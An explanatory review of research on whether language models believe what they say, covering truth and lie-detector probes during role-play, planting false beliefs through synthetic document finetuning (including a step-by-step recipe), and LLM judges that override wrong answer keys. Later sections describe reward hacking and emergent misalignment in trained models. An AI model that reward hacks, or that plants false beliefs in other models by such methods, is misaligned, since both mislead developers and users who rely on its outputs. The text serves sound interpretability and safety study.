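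The formal guarantees cover only the reasoner's steps, which need no belief about medicine, and not the model's answers, which come from its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training). If the model wrongly verifies the claim that a drug is safe and fails to refute it, the reasoner will correctly derive conclusions from a false premise, and nothing in the logic will flag the mistake.

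## Whether a model can voice a claim and still represent it as false

Language models often state falsehoods on request, for instance when they write fiction or argue an assigned side in a debate. If a model can state a claim without accepting it, its activations should still represent the claim as false while it does so. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested for this in models playing historical characters, whose mistaken beliefs are fairly well known.

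### Playing a character from the past

The characters were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers had a model write 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false today but which the character would probably have believed. One of Darwin's was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." Another 120 were false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. All 240 statements are false, so their truth can't explain a difference between the two sets.

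The simplest way to create a character was a system prompt describing who it was, when it lived and what it could know. The researchers also finetuned models on 300 answers written in the character's voice. A deeper method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit the description over its own out-of-character ones, and then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character. For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training (here, on bad medical advice) makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations.

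The researchers put the truth probe's scores on a common scale. If $s$ is the score of a statement, and $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_T$ are the average scores of known false and true statements, the calibrated score is

$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_F}{\bar{s}_T - \bar{s}_F}$$

The average false statement therefore scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. For example, if raw scores average −2 for false statements and 2 for true ones, a statement with a raw score of −1 gets 0.25. The "lift" is how far training moves a set of false statements up this scale.

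Two further tests looked at behaviour. In the challenge test, the researchers wrote the false claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model stood by it. In the follow-up test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. If the claim is that foul air causes cholera, for instance, one could ask how a city should prevent an outbreak. Llama 3.3 70B gave these results:

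| Training | Lift towards "true" | Claims defended | Follow-up answers that fit the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on the character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Finetuning on the character's answers changed how the model talked far more than what it represented as true. The finetuned model answered questions about its identity in character 98.4% of the time, yet it gave up most of the claims believed in the character's era as soon as someone questioned them. It defended 64.9% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so it wasn't simply giving in to any challenge. It also often retracted a claim while staying in character.

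The three lifts are less comparable than they look in the table. The 0.05 is a direct before-and-after change, while the 0.124 is the difference between the change for era-believed statements and the change for the matched falsehoods. At a later layer, that difference was 0.201 with a probe retrained on the new model but only 0.04 with the original probe. Further checks suggest that much of this discrepancy comes from calibration and that the shift is real. After training, the model was also 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts that the character could not have accepted.

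The 0.28 comes from falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Ordinary false facts hardly moved. But the 56% covers every kind of falsehood in the test, including harmless ones such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", which the misaligned model also defended at high rates. Some of its apparent conviction therefore looks like general stubbornness. A model can defend a claim without representing it as true, so the challenge test alone is weak evidence of belief.

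### What the character would have believed

Putting Llama 3.3 70B into character lowered its probe scores for every kind of statement, including simple truths, but lowered them least for falsehoods believed in the character's era. With a system prompt, the raw scores of these era-believed statements, relative to matched falsehoods, were 0.86 higher with the character than without it. This relative increase occurred for all 15 characters.

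Part of this gap does not come from the character. When Sturgeon and colleagues evoked a character by giving the model 32 facts about the character's life, the gap was 0.88. Facts about the other characters produced a gap of 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts, such as ones about Antarctica, still produced about 0.35. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the matching facts produced a gap in favour of the era-believed statements, and one set of encyclopedia facts produced a large gap in the opposite direction. The gap also depends on the layer where it is measured. After finetuning, it was 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale at layer 30 and undetectable with a retrained probe at layer 56. The layer-30 figures need particular caution because the original probe did no better than chance at nearby layers when the researchers tested it on text in chat format.

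Even with those doubts, role-play doesn't seem to be purely verbal, if that means that only the output changes. The role affects how the model processes what it reads. It is closer to the truth that the model doesn't come to represent the character's errors as facts. Finetuning moved era-believed statements from about 0.38 to 0.43, while truths of the same period scored 0.86. (The errors started well above 0 presumably because they sound more plausible than the average falsehood.)

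The model also seems to represent the character's opinions separately from truth. A second probe distinguished era-believed statements from the matched ones with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. The model can therefore represent "Darwin would have agreed" and "this is true" as different properties, as a historian would. The truth scores were still somewhat related to behaviour. The finetuned models defended about 7% of claims with fairly low scores and 27% of those with fairly high ones.

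### False answers in the model's own words

In the experiment, each probed statement appeared as something the user had written, so the probe measured how a model in character represents a falsehood it reads rather than one it voices. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's side of the conversation, but the model still hadn't produced them.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes could distinguish the answers a model generated as an ordinary assistant from those it generated while playing a character. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and the newer Gemma 4 31B to play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, a model playing a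 conspiracy theorist answered that the government had obviously faked it. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly and consistently as an ordinary assistant.

A probe could succeed just by detecting which system prompt preceded an answer. To rule this out, the researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B. Each number is the probability that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a lower number means the probe tends to rank false answers higher.

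| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false sentences, as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| The same sentences, as the assistant's replies | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| The assistant's replies, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probe trained on "Did you lie?" appeared to work well, but it ranked most pairs backwards when the prompts matched. The researchers suspected that many probes respond to whether an answer follows the prompt. They tested this with questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets, so that the right answer, "(13)", broke the instruction and the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. Nearly every earlier probe ranked the wrong answers above the right ones. The only exception gave reversed scores on some of the other tests.

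The best probe in the table was the researchers' own. Its training data included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer, which made that answer both obedient and very likely, so neither obedience nor likelihood could help the probe find the truth. As expected, it passed the tests built around those two properties. It also ranked the characters' answers almost perfectly, even though the characters weren't in its training data.

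This is the most direct evidence that a model can voice a claim and represent it as false. The first row of the table also raises doubts about the probe used by Sturgeon and colleagues, which was also trained on plain text. But they had checked that their probe worked in chat format at the later of the two layers they used, where it scored 0.92 on simple facts.

Results for the two Gemma models were similar. The new probe never scored below 0.9, and the older ones often failed more badly than on Llama. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the tests for obedience and likelihood but scored 0.171 when the prompts matched, so something else must have caused the low score. Each conversation was a single question and answer, and a model that drifts into a role over hours of conversation might behave differently. A good probe shows only that the information is present in the model. Herrmann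 and Levinstein's standard of use would also require showing that the model draws on it, for example when it drops the role and corrects itself.

### Premises that move the score

Context other than a character prompt can also affect a truth probe. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed one or more premises before the statement they were scoring. In one set of prompts, the model "looks at" a picture it can't see. The prompt describes the picture as "Four children are playing in some water" and says this description is correct. The probe then scores the statement "The children are wet."

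Relevant premises had a large effect. On school science questions, one probe of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave answers an average probability of about 0.5 without premises. With premises, the average rose to 0.78 for answers the premises supported and fell to 0.24 for answers they contradicted. This probe had learned from statements without premises, so it hadn't simply learned to look for them.

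That could be noise, belief (if the model now takes the children to be wet), or supposition (if it represents only that they are wet given the description).

Some of the premises' effect on probe scores is certainly noise. The researchers replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters, neither of which should matter. For probes trained without premises, the replacement text often moved a score about as much as the real premise had. Probes trained with premises did better, but irrelevant text still had about 40% to 80% of the real premises' effect.

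Another version of the picture prompts called the description incorrect. If the model were supposing that the prompt was true, the word "incorrect" should have made "The children are wet" less likely. Instead, one probe's average score for supported statements was 0.67 after a description marked correct and 0.71 after one marked incorrect. This resembles the result for Gilbert's interrupted students, who remembered the definition and forgot the word "false", but it is weak evidence of acceptance.

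"Wet" goes with "water" whatever the label says, and these are small models from 2023 and 2024.

Two other results suggest that more than word association is involved. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of the OLMo 7B model and found that whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise mattered much more in the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions. This suggests that such training makes a model more likely to follow what a prompt asserts, even when that contradicts the model's own view. When they pushed the activations for a premise towards "false" in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the scores of statements that followed from it dropped by up to about ten percentage points. So the model computes one statement's position on the truth direction partly from another's.

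Neither result distinguishes belief from supposition. A supposition should lapse in a new conversation or when the user says "now forget the picture", but these experiments didn't test for that.

Falsehoods in a prompt don't always make a probe less accurate. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B five worked examples before each exam question. Probes were about equally accurate on the final answer whether all five examples were correct or three were wrong.

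### Sentences with "not" in them

The objections to truth probes go back to Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on an early LLaMA model using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes classified 81% to 83% of new scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Also training the probes on the original scientific statements and some negated sentences about companies raised this accuracy to only 53% to 60%.

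Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels. It searches for a probe whose scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. Accuracy was 50% to 57%, and the probes had mostly learned to spot which sentence contained the negation. Better data might fix that, but the researchers argue that coherence could never be enough. Let $P(x)$ mean that people commonly believe $x$. Then

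$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

So a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" is just as coherent as one that detects "true", and the same goes for any other property in place of "commonly believed".

Bao and colleagues reply that the problem was in the models. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They counted any result better than chance as working, which is a low standard, but the trend supports their explanation.

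A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on positive statements ranks negated ones almost perfectly backwards. It scores "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, as if the "not" weren't there. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe works on both kinds of statement. The choice of layer can't explain why the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed, because those probes read the last few layers. The weakness of the early model is the better explanation.

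Work on stronger models hasn't settled whether probes detect truth or common opinion. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture an overlap between fact and widely held opinion. The role-play study can't separate the two either, because hardly anyone now believes in the aether, so a probe for common opinion would have given much the same result as a probe for truth.

Probes also have trouble with claims that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about whether two cities are in the same country, then tested it on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. It did barely better than chance (0.57), although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. When a probe gives a claim like this a low score, that may mean only that the probe doesn't apply to it.

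### Truth or the likely answer

A more recent criticism is that probes detect which answer a model is likely to give. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, group all the ways a model might express the same answer to a question and add up their probabilities. They call the group an answer basin and the total its mass. If a model would say "Lyles" in one form or another 70% of the time, that answer has a mass of 0.7. They hypothesize that the directions researchers have found for truth, safety or bias in question answering actually follow this mass.

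Correct answers are usually also the likely ones, so the researchers separated correctness from likelihood. They trained some probes on questions where the model strongly preferred the right answer and others on questions where it strongly preferred a wrong one, using accurate labels for both. On new questions, the first probes did better than choosing the answer with the most probable wording, and the second did worse, for all four models and all three sets of questions.

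Another experiment trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model rated more likely. Although it was never trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, such a probe for Gemma 3 12B picked the right answer to science exam questions 83% of the time, compared with 65% for choosing by wording.

The researchers also added a fixed direction, built to favour correct answers, to the activations of Gemma 3 4B. This direction favoured whichever answer the model already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong.

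These results are strong evidence against treating a probe as a detector of truth. They are weaker evidence against using one to find out what a model believes, because a belief probe should score the model's mistakes as true. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's strength of belief by the probabilities of its answers, a measure close to what Yu and colleagues call mass.

In role-play, a model's likeliest answer can differ from what it believes. A model playing a flat-earther will most likely say that the Earth is flat, so a probe that tracked the likeliest answer in the current conversation would score that claim as true. Under the same character prompt, the best probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested ranked the true answer higher, even though the model was less likely to give it. That probe could still be detecting the answer the model would give as an ordinary assistant, which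 is roughly what those researchers mean by its default belief. Yu and colleagues' experiments can't settle this because they used models without assistant training, which have no such default.

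## Whether learning about a claim in training makes a model accept it

A role or a premise in a prompt affects a model only while the prompt is in its context. Training changes the model's weights, so what it learns carries over into every later conversation. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, May 2026), the source of the Ed Sheeran example, in effect tested the Spinozan prediction that a model will accept a claim from its training documents even if the documents call it false.

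The study used a version of synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. The recipe that Slocum and colleagues used for their planted claims works like this:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details and consequences.
2. Have a language model think of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then write them, criticise them and revise them.
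3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the model doesn't start bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train the model to predict all this text. The usual method is LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones.

### Training on documents labelled false

Mayne and colleagues invented six claims, including that Sheeran won the 100 metres and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences to the start and end of each document warning that the story was fabricated. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on the documents for each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim, some designed to catch a model that was only repeating the claim.

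| What the model received | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings, placed in the prompt | 15.3% |

Training without warnings raised belief by about 90 percentage points, and adding warnings reduced that increase by fewer than four points. Belief stayed at a similar level when the researchers also put a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. The model could understand the warnings, since it rejected most of the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt. Warnings also had little effect when the researchers trained GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model.

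Adding the true version, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced belief a good deal, though less for the more plausible claims. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim worked best. The researchers tested this on two claims by writing new documents that treated each one as a myth, with sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other.

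The 7% belief rate came from the claim that Brennan Holloway, a man the researchers invented, works as a dentist. The trained model denied this when asked open questions but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, belief fell to 1.6%. So most of the 7% probably reflected an association between the name and the profession rather than acceptance of the claim.

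"The following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" give a reader the same information, and a model that weighed what its documents reported would learn the same thing from both. These models learned that Sheeran won from the first wording and that he did not win from the second. This suggests that training stores the content of a sentence much more readily than a verdict on it in an adjacent sentence.

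The smaller Qwen model's belief in the claims also rose from 12% to above 97% when the researchers marked them as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true. They also trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each preceded by a warning not to respond that way. One model picked up the bad behaviour about as often as it did without the warnings, though this was not true of every model.

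### Why the warnings fail

Part of the reason lies in what the training rewards. For a document with a warning at the top, training reduces the quantity

$$L = -\log P(\text{story} \mid \text{warning})$$

which gets smaller as the model finds the story more predictable. A model can achieve this by expecting the Sheeran story only after a warning, or by expecting it everywhere. Every document about Sheeran carries a warning, so both solutions fit the documents equally well, and nothing in them favours the one a careful reader would choose.

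Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to predict documents about a false claim without believing the claim. They trained the smaller Qwen model on documents claiming that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, with repeated reminders that this was false, together with 150 questions about the claim and answers that didn't endorse it. The model learned to deny the eruption, and it predicted new documents of the same kind just as well as a model trained without the questions. When the researchers continued training the first model on the documents alone, its belief in the eruption quickly rose.

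The researchers conclude that models are biased towards representing claims as true. A model can learn the documents and still treat the claim as false, but further training moves it away from doing so. This resembles Gilbert's account of human belief, but the researchers acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because it doesn't identify the source of the bias.

Several rival explanations are possible, and some would mean the effect occurs only in this kind of experiment. For example, LoRA might change what a model repeats without properly updating how it represents the world. The researchers got stable results with LoRA adapters of different sizes, but they didn't try training all the weights.

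The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is a more promising explanation. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on false documents, each preceded by a tag containing its claim. At their lowest learning rate, the model accepted claims only when the tag was present. At two and four times that rate, it also accepted them without the tag. This doesn't settle the matter, because the tags stated the claims instead of denying them, but it shows that a higher learning rate can make a model accept claims outside the context in which it learned them.

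Models may also have seen too few documents with prominent warnings in training to learn what the warnings imply. In the main experiment, each model saw one claim with one kind of label, so nothing in that training required it to learn that labels matter. Mayne and colleagues ran a small test of whether training on many labelled claims would help. The results were mixed, and a larger trial would be worthwhile.

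Those documents also contained nothing that competed with the false story. A model's original training data includes texts about Hogwarts and many others that make clear it is fictional, and models rarely mistake it for a real school. But planted claims don't need to dominate the training data to change a model's beliefs. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained models on documents about why people use AI assistants, and a model's beliefs about users shifted even when documents describing users as exploitative made up only 1% of the training text. Those documents carried no warnings, so nobody yet knows whether warnings would work better when the planted claims make up so little of the text.

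Two smaller experiments suggest that a model is less likely to come to believe a claim in training if the prompt already contains it. Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model to reply with the document, but not to predict the paragraph. The model didn't come to believe the claim at all. Slocum and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained a model on conversations that opened with a list of false facts and an order to pretend they were true. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs.

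A simpler explanation may cover both cases. If the claim is already in the prompt, the model can predict the rest of the text from what it has just read, so its weights need to store little. On this account, a model becomes committed to a claim when it has to supply the claim from memory. But the instruction to pretend worked less completely in documents than in conversations, so this may be only part of the explanation.

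### Checking a claim after training on it

If a model checks claims against what it believes, planting a false claim in it should make it worse at recognizing that the claim is false. Slocum and colleagues tested this by planting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They got an answer that contained the planted claim, then told the model that the answer contained something false and asked it to identify the error and answer the question again.

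The claims fell into four groups. The table's last column gives the results of a demanding probe, which the researchers trained on a smaller model to tell planted falsehoods from both natural and planted truths.

| Type of claim | Example | Result of the critique | Could the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually missed | No |
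| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually missed | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually missed | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often caught | Yes |

One of the planted claims was that in August 2022 Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, but 59% rejected it. When asked what was false in a text reporting the approval, the trained model objected to a detail about a six-week abortion ban, then argued against its own objection and repeated that the amendment had passed. A model that had the same claim only in its system prompt immediately identified the error and gave the correct result.

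The trained model searched for a mistake, as instructed, but training had overwritten the fact it needed. Similarly, the LLM judges graded finance answers badly when they had got the question wrong themselves.

Planted claims also held up in debate, though the blatant ones were again the weakest. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because in the Kansas debate the opposing model did not point out that the amendment had lost. It argued instead that such a narrow win could hardly have brought in a ban immediately. The trained model replied that the situation was complicated and maintained its claim.

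The gravity claim behaved differently. Newton's law makes the force between two masses fall with the square of the distance between them:

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Researchers trained a model on a false force law, with $r^3$ in place of $r^2$, under which doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to critique a text that stated it, the model correctly identified the law as false.

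Training had evidently added the false law without erasing the true one, and the task determined which one the model used. Mandelbaum's suggestion that people store contradictory beliefs in separate fragments would fit this model fairly well. An explicit request to look for errors can therefore expose a falsehood that the model otherwise relies on. The true law is probably so easy to recover because much of the model's other knowledge depends on it, whereas very little depends on a vote in Kansas.

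A claim's prior plausibility predicted how well the model accepted it after training. Before training the model on the claims, the researchers measured the probability it gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were much weaker predictors.

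More time to think hardly helped. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. With the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F, it sometimes recalled that the common advice was 350°F but still chose 450°F. Longer reasoning can expose a contradiction, but only if the model treats the planted claim as the one that might be wrong.

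Outside evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the real events, the trained models' belief in the planted claims fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account had a similarly strong effect on a model with no planted claims. The trained models were deferring to an authoritative source, and they would probably have deferred to an inaccurate one too.

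A sceptic could object that the trained models were only acting as if they believed the claims. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one playing the role of a believer. The best attempt to do so puts models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm, which gives a model that is only pretending a reason to stop. Slocum and colleagues found that, in these situations, a model instructed to pretend abandoned subtle falsehoods and false events much more often than a trained model did. This is evidence against pretence, although *How can you tell* warns that models don't always refuse to role-play harmful beliefs.

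### Reading a claim and training on it

Sutradhar and Roger compared how reading a false claim and training on it affect a model's activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into words, to measure how prominent words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" were. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false claim in the prompt made these words much more prominent. In models trained on documents about one false claim, other false claims still had this effect, but the claim from training did not.

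Training had suppressed the model's reaction to one claim but left its general ability to detect falsehoods largely intact. The model is small, and finding few words like "false" doesn't establish that it believed the claim. But the finding fits the critique results, in which models missed the one error they had been trained on.

Training a model on a claim often makes the model accept it, even when the documents deny the claim, but merely reading the claim does not. Gilbert's students lost track of the word "false" when a tone interrupted them as they learned, whereas these models mostly took the warning into account when they read the documents but not after they were trained on them.

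Training can, however, narrow the difference between reading a claim in a prompt and being trained on it. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt, so they trained one on documents about thousands of claims, with each document's claim in the tag. They then tested it on claims it had never seen and counted answers that relied on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

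The original model sometimes went along with a tagged claim too, but it almost always mentioned the claim's source, as people do when they are only supposing something is true. After the training, the model treated tagged claims much less like suppositions, and the lens no longer detected signs that it considered them false. The new model still gave up claims under challenge more readily than models trained on a single claim, so it accepted the claims it read less firmly than those models accepted theirs.

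### Effects on other judgments

Accepting a claim can also distort how a model checks other claims. In the *Social Priors* experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on matched sets of documents that differed only in the main motive they attributed to people who use AI assistants. The copies trained to believe that users mostly want to exploit others attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. These copies also revised their judgment less when they were shown the user's earlier requests. None of the documents described these users, so the models were applying a general premise to new cases and giving too little weight to the evidence about each user.

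*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training makes true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false claim became worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from invented ones. A checker trained on one false claim might therefore be slightly less reliable on unrelated claims.

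At other times a planted claim has too little influence. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes models at the safety organisation Apollo Research that could recall a planted claim when asked about it directly but didn't use it in tasks where it mattered. Writing documents closer to those tasks helped. A model that has learned a claim in this limited way might answer wrongly when asked about it and still carry out a check correctly, because it doesn't use the claim in its reasoning.

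Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a planted claim that passed the usual tests but didn't work as a belief should. They were studying reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment, just as training on bad medical advice can. Earlier work had shown that a training prompt describing the cheating as acceptable largely prevents the misalignment, presumably because the model no longer learns to see itself as a wrongdoer.

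Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same thing with a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and the model then defended this view under self-critique and in debate. Next, they trained it on coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating. It became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, with training runs scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of bad behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. When they used the prompt instead, the scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

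Their explanation is that synthetic documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, in this case the one between cheating and being a bad actor. Alternatively, the model may not have used the planted view while writing code, as happened with some of the claims at Apollo. But the documents made it learn to cheat faster, so they had at least some influence on its coding. The planted view is also partly a value judgment, and training on one may work differently from training on a claim about a vote or an oven. Even so, a model that defends a claim against criticism may not have fully accepted it.

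## Whether a model can judge by a standard or premise it rejects

A model that has accepted a planted falsehood often misses it when checking a text. The opposite problem arises when a model must apply a standard or reason from a premise that it rejects. Graders sometimes work from an answer key they disagree with, and logicians routinely assess arguments whose premises nobody believes.

### Grading against a wrong answer key

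Lee and colleagues studied this by putting wrong answers into the key. One of their questions asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The reference answer was Shere Khan, and the researchers replaced it with Bing Russell, an American actor. They also had a model write an answer to fit each reference, which gives four pairings:

| Reference | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
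| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

The judge is supposed to grade against the reference, so in the last row it should accept Bing Russell. But GPT-4o marked that answer incorrect, and wrote in its reasoning that the reference was wrong and the answer repeated the mistake.

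With $N$ questions and two answers to each, a judge's accuracy under one kind of reference is

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\text{number of right verdicts}}{2N}$$

and the gap is its accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the swapped ones. A judge that always followed the reference would have a gap of zero. The table gives results for SciQ, a set of school science questions, when the researchers took the wrong references at random from other questions with the same type of answer.

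| Judge | Original references | Swapped references | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy of about 50% came from marking nearly everything incorrect, not from guessing. Under swapped references, it accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the reference and rejected 85.5% of the true answers, which didn't match. It behaved as if an answer had to both match the reference and be true. The reasoning version of the smaller Qwen-3-4B accepted 92.7% of the matching answers but rejected only 24.0% of the true ones, as if either matching or being true were enough. Both models used the reference, but neither treated it as the only standard. GPT-5, from August 2025 and the newest judge in the study, mostly judged answers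 by the reference alone.

The gap is larger when the reference conflicts more sharply with what the judge learned in training. When the wrong answer was plausible, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ fell to 22 points. Gaps were also smaller for facts that change quickly, for which a judge's training is less reliable.

The gap nearly vanished when the researchers used the judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference. Lee and colleagues infer that judges can carry out the procedure and fail only when the reference conflicts with their knowledge. But in this test the original reference contradicted the judge's own answer, and the judges graded about as well with it as with the swapped one. Perhaps they held their wrong answers weakly, or recognised the right answer. Either way, a judge probably overrides a reference only when it contradicts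 a belief the judge is confident about.

Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference helped only a little, cutting its gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, and asking it to reason step by step raised the gap to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had relied on its own knowledge over the reference. Yet the Qwen model trained to reason did far better than the ordinary version. Reasoning gives a judge more opportunity to notice a conflict between the reference and its own knowledge, but whether it then follows the reference depends on how it interprets its task.

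### Whether overriding the reference is a mistake

Lee and colleagues consider it a mistake for a judge to override the reference. The reference may be more recent than the judge's training data, and some datasets use false answers on purpose. Some grading prompts are explicit about this. The one in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the judge to accept an answer only if it means the same as the reference, and not to rely on external knowledge, so a judge that overrides the reference there has failed at its task.

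But references can be wrong by accident. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) describes a case from a test of conversational memory in which the reference was inconsistent about the weekday of an event. Two human judges marked a model's answer wrong. An LLM judge checked the dialogue, found that the event was on a Saturday, and correctly accepted the answer.

Other cases are less clear. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, which found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the annotators took it to be about the cast of the 2003 film. The answer said that the two children in the story have no names, and the judge accepted it based on its own knowledge. The researchers counted this as an error but admitted that the answer was hard to fault. One error in 30 suggests that serious conflicts are rare in ordinary grading.

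Whether a judge should override the reference depends on what its verdict means. If "correct" means "matches the reference", a judge that rejects Bing Russell has reported something false. If it means "true", the reference is only evidence, and a well-informed judge should sometimes go against it. A judge could serve both purposes by reporting that the answer matches the reference and that the reference looks wrong. GPT-4o had identified both facts about the Mowgli question, but its one-word verdict could express only one of them.

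The usefulness of a reference as evidence also varies. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer. On such questions, judges given a reference had a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for judges given the relevant source material. When judges checked sentences about an article, where many different sentences would be acceptable, those given a reference without the article did no better than those given neither (0.552 against 0.565), because the reference led them to reject correct sentences.

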